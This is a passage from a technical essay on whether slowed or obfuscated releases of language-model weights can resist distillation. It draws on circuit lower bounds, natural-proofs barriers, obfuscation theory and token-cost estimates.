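B is also awkward to define. If the baseline could be *any* program, it could be one that already contains an excellent student model. B would then be tiny, no attacker could beat it, and every scheme would pass. The definition therefore has to count the work of building anything the baseline attacker starts with, except models that are already public. B then depends on what people know how to do, so a mathematician can't calculate it from the scheme alone.

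### Proving that no cheap program exists

Proving that a scheme meets the definition requires showing that every good enough program takes too many resources either to run or to find.

The first option fails for any program that costs 1 unit or more per token, because the original weights are such a program and give the same answers as the released model at an eighth of the cost. The proof would have to show that nobody can find those weights, or anything equally useful, from W′. A time-lock puzzle also has a hidden shortcut, but its solver must produce one exact number, and a nearly correct one is worthless.

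One might hope to prove that programs needing less compute than the original are too small to be good enough. Complexity theorists call such a result a circuit lower bound. The version for neural networks in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) is close to what a developer needs, because it allows errors and averages them over a chosen distribution of inputs. A function with d inputs counts as hard for networks of some depth if no network of that depth, with size polynomial in d, can bring the average error below every tolerance of the form 1/poly(d).

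Such bounds are rare, and in 1997 Razborov and Rudich found a reason. Most known proofs of this kind are what they called *natural*: they provide an efficient test that most functions pass and no easily computed function passes. Pseudorandom functions are easy to compute but look random to every efficient test. The test from a natural proof would distinguish them from truly random functions, so if pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can establish such a bound against circuits that can compute them.

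Fairly shallow networks are powerful enough for this barrier to apply. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) describes candidate pseudorandom functions that fit into threshold circuits with four layers. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total is high enough, much like a unit in a neural network. The barrier therefore makes it hard to prove that layers beyond the fourth help such circuits, and language models have dozens of layers.

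Any claim about what nobody can prove may go out of date quickly. In November 2026, AI systems proved several lower bounds that had seemed out of reach. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each proved that computing the permanent, a relative of the determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Proofs of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, 9/4, and of the number of steps a Fourier transform needs followed a day later. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he had never expected a lower bound above 2 for matrix multiplication to be much easier than P ≠ NP, and now thinks a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

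For now, though, the new theorems are a long way from a trained network. The matrix multiplication paper also yields a lower bound for ordinary logic circuits that check whether a list contains repeats. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to the length of the input, as Faisal reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (2026). The exact form is in Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). For a list of 2^w words with 2w bits each, or n bits altogether, the circuit needs more gates than:

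- (n · w^η − 3n) / 4, once w is large enough

The proof shows that η is above zero but gives no value for it. If η were 0.1, the formula would be negative until w passed 59,049, and the list would then have about 10^17,780 bits, far more than any computer could store. A developer would need a bound that separates 0.25 units from 8 for one network of one fixed size, on typical questions, with mistakes allowed. The function that network computes also has no short definition, only billions of trained numbers.

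When a proof is missing, the usual approach is to assume that some problem is hard, but that has become riskier too. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models proved in October that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis held that a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve, and many other lower bounds depended on it. A stronger version, now also known to be false, was the main reason to believe the orthogonal vectors conjecture, on which some proofs of work rely. The conjecture may still be true.

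### Hiding a program that people can learn

Even if a developer could disguise the released model perfectly, the benefit would depend on how easily people can learn the model from its answers.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, give the proof that perfect disguise is impossible in general. Their simplest example uses two programs that share secret strings α and β:

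- C outputs β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise.
- D takes another program as its input, and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β.

Anyone who holds both programs, however well disguised, can run D on C and get a 1. Someone who can only query the two programs would have to guess α, and would almost certainly get only zeros.

The example works because nobody can learn C from its answers. If people can learn a function exactly by asking questions, having the program gives them nothing extra. Barak and colleagues point out that such functions are trivial to obfuscate, because a developer can learn the function the same way and publish the resulting program. This hides the original program perfectly but doesn't protect the function, since an attacker can learn it by asking the same questions.

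Language models aren't exactly learnable in this sense, but a distiller doesn't need an exact copy. Barak and colleagues also consider an attacker who only has to match the program's output on many random inputs. This is hard to do from answers alone when the function is hard to learn even approximately. Their example is a pseudorandom function, where earlier answers don't help predict the next one. A useful language model is nearly the opposite. Its developer made it by running a learning algorithm on examples, and a distiller can get better examples from the model's answers than from ordinary text.

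Parts of a model do resemble a random function. Knowing a thousand entries in a phone book doesn't help anyone guess the next, so a student can learn such facts only by asking for each one. This may partly explain why Zhan and colleagues' best Qwen student nearly matched its teacher in maths but scored 11 points lower on a broad test of knowledge, although a smaller model also has less room to store facts.

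A weaker kind of obfuscation might still hide the fast weights inside a slow model. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, define an obfuscator as best-possible if its output leaks no more than any other program of similar size that computes the same function. They prove that for efficient obfuscators this is equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation. To show that indistinguishability obfuscation is best-possible, suppose an attacker can learn something from the obfuscated version of program C₁. Anyone with an equivalent program C₂ of the same size can obfuscate it and learn the same thing with the same attack, because no efficient test can tell the two obfuscated programs apart, so C₂ also leaked that information.

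For a slow release, this means that the obfuscated model hides the fast weights if *some* program of the same size that gives the same answers hides them. Nobody has shown that such a program exists, and Cheng and colleagues' argument that obfuscation would give a secure OML scheme lacks this proof.

Even the best-possible obfuscation can also hide nothing. Goldwasser and Rothblum give the example of ordered decision diagrams, simple programs that read their input once from left to right. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, which is easy to compute, and converting a program to that form is a perfect best-possible obfuscation among diagrams. But if the function accepts only one password, anyone can read it off the smallest diagram. They accept that their definition gives "no absolute guarantee about what information is hidden".

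### Estimates, limits and exact copies

A defender of the definition can reply that nobody has proved AES secure either. Cryptographers publish how much computation the best known attack takes and revise the figure when someone finds a better attack. A developer could likewise publish the smallest q at which any known attack succeeds, which would be useful for comparing schemes even without a proof of security. TaylorMLP at N = 8 fails after roughly 1,100 tokens. A scheme whose only known weakness was distillation, as in the example, would fail after about a billion, roughly a million times as many.

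In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed a quantum attack on module lattices, the structures behind several new encryption standards. Its running time grows much more slowly with one of the lattice's dimensions than cryptographers had expected. At the sizes people use, however, it needs far more computation than older attacks, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest keys. The concrete estimates of these standards' security therefore stand for now, but the group expects the attack to improve. CIRG recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and designing systems so that people can replace a scheme quickly.

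Neither recommendation works well for released models. A developer can't replace a file that people have already downloaded, and can't build in a large safety margin, because the break-even point stays close to D however slow the model is. Better distillation methods also reduce D for every model already released. If an attacker found a way to use 40 times fewer tokens, the break-even point in the example would drop from 1.13 billion to 28 million.

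Another reply is to limit q. A developer could claim only that a single user who generates fewer than a billion tokens gains nothing by distilling the model on their own. That would suit a free trial, the intended use of TaylorMLP, and contracts could cover the large hosting companies. Once anyone had published a student model, the claim would still be true but of little use.

If every answer needs permission, the owner can instead limit how much text the teacher produces. The limit has to apply to all users together, because attackers can pool their allowances. But a million honest users who each get one 1,000-token answer together receive a billion tokens, as much as the student in the example needs. A total limit is therefore practical only for models that people use rarely and value highly. A drug-design model that gave 10,000 such answers a year would take a century to produce a billion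 tokens, though a student copying only one narrow skill may need far fewer.

The remaining option is a weaker guarantee that protects only the exact weights. A student model doesn't contain those weights, so distillation wouldn't contradict a proof of this guarantee, but Yang and colleagues consider it too weak to be useful.

One can strengthen it by keeping the candidate definition and making ε very small, say 0.02. The attacker then has to reproduce nearly all of the released model's quality at a lower cost. The DeepSeek students and most 4-bit copies would fail to do this. The test becomes expensive, because distinguishing an error rate of 20% from one of 20.4% takes about 40,000 questions. The guarantee's value depends on who wants the last few per cent of quality. R1 solved about seven percentage points more of the competition problems than its best student. A mathematician might pay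 for that difference, but a company that needs a cheap chatbot probably wouldn't.
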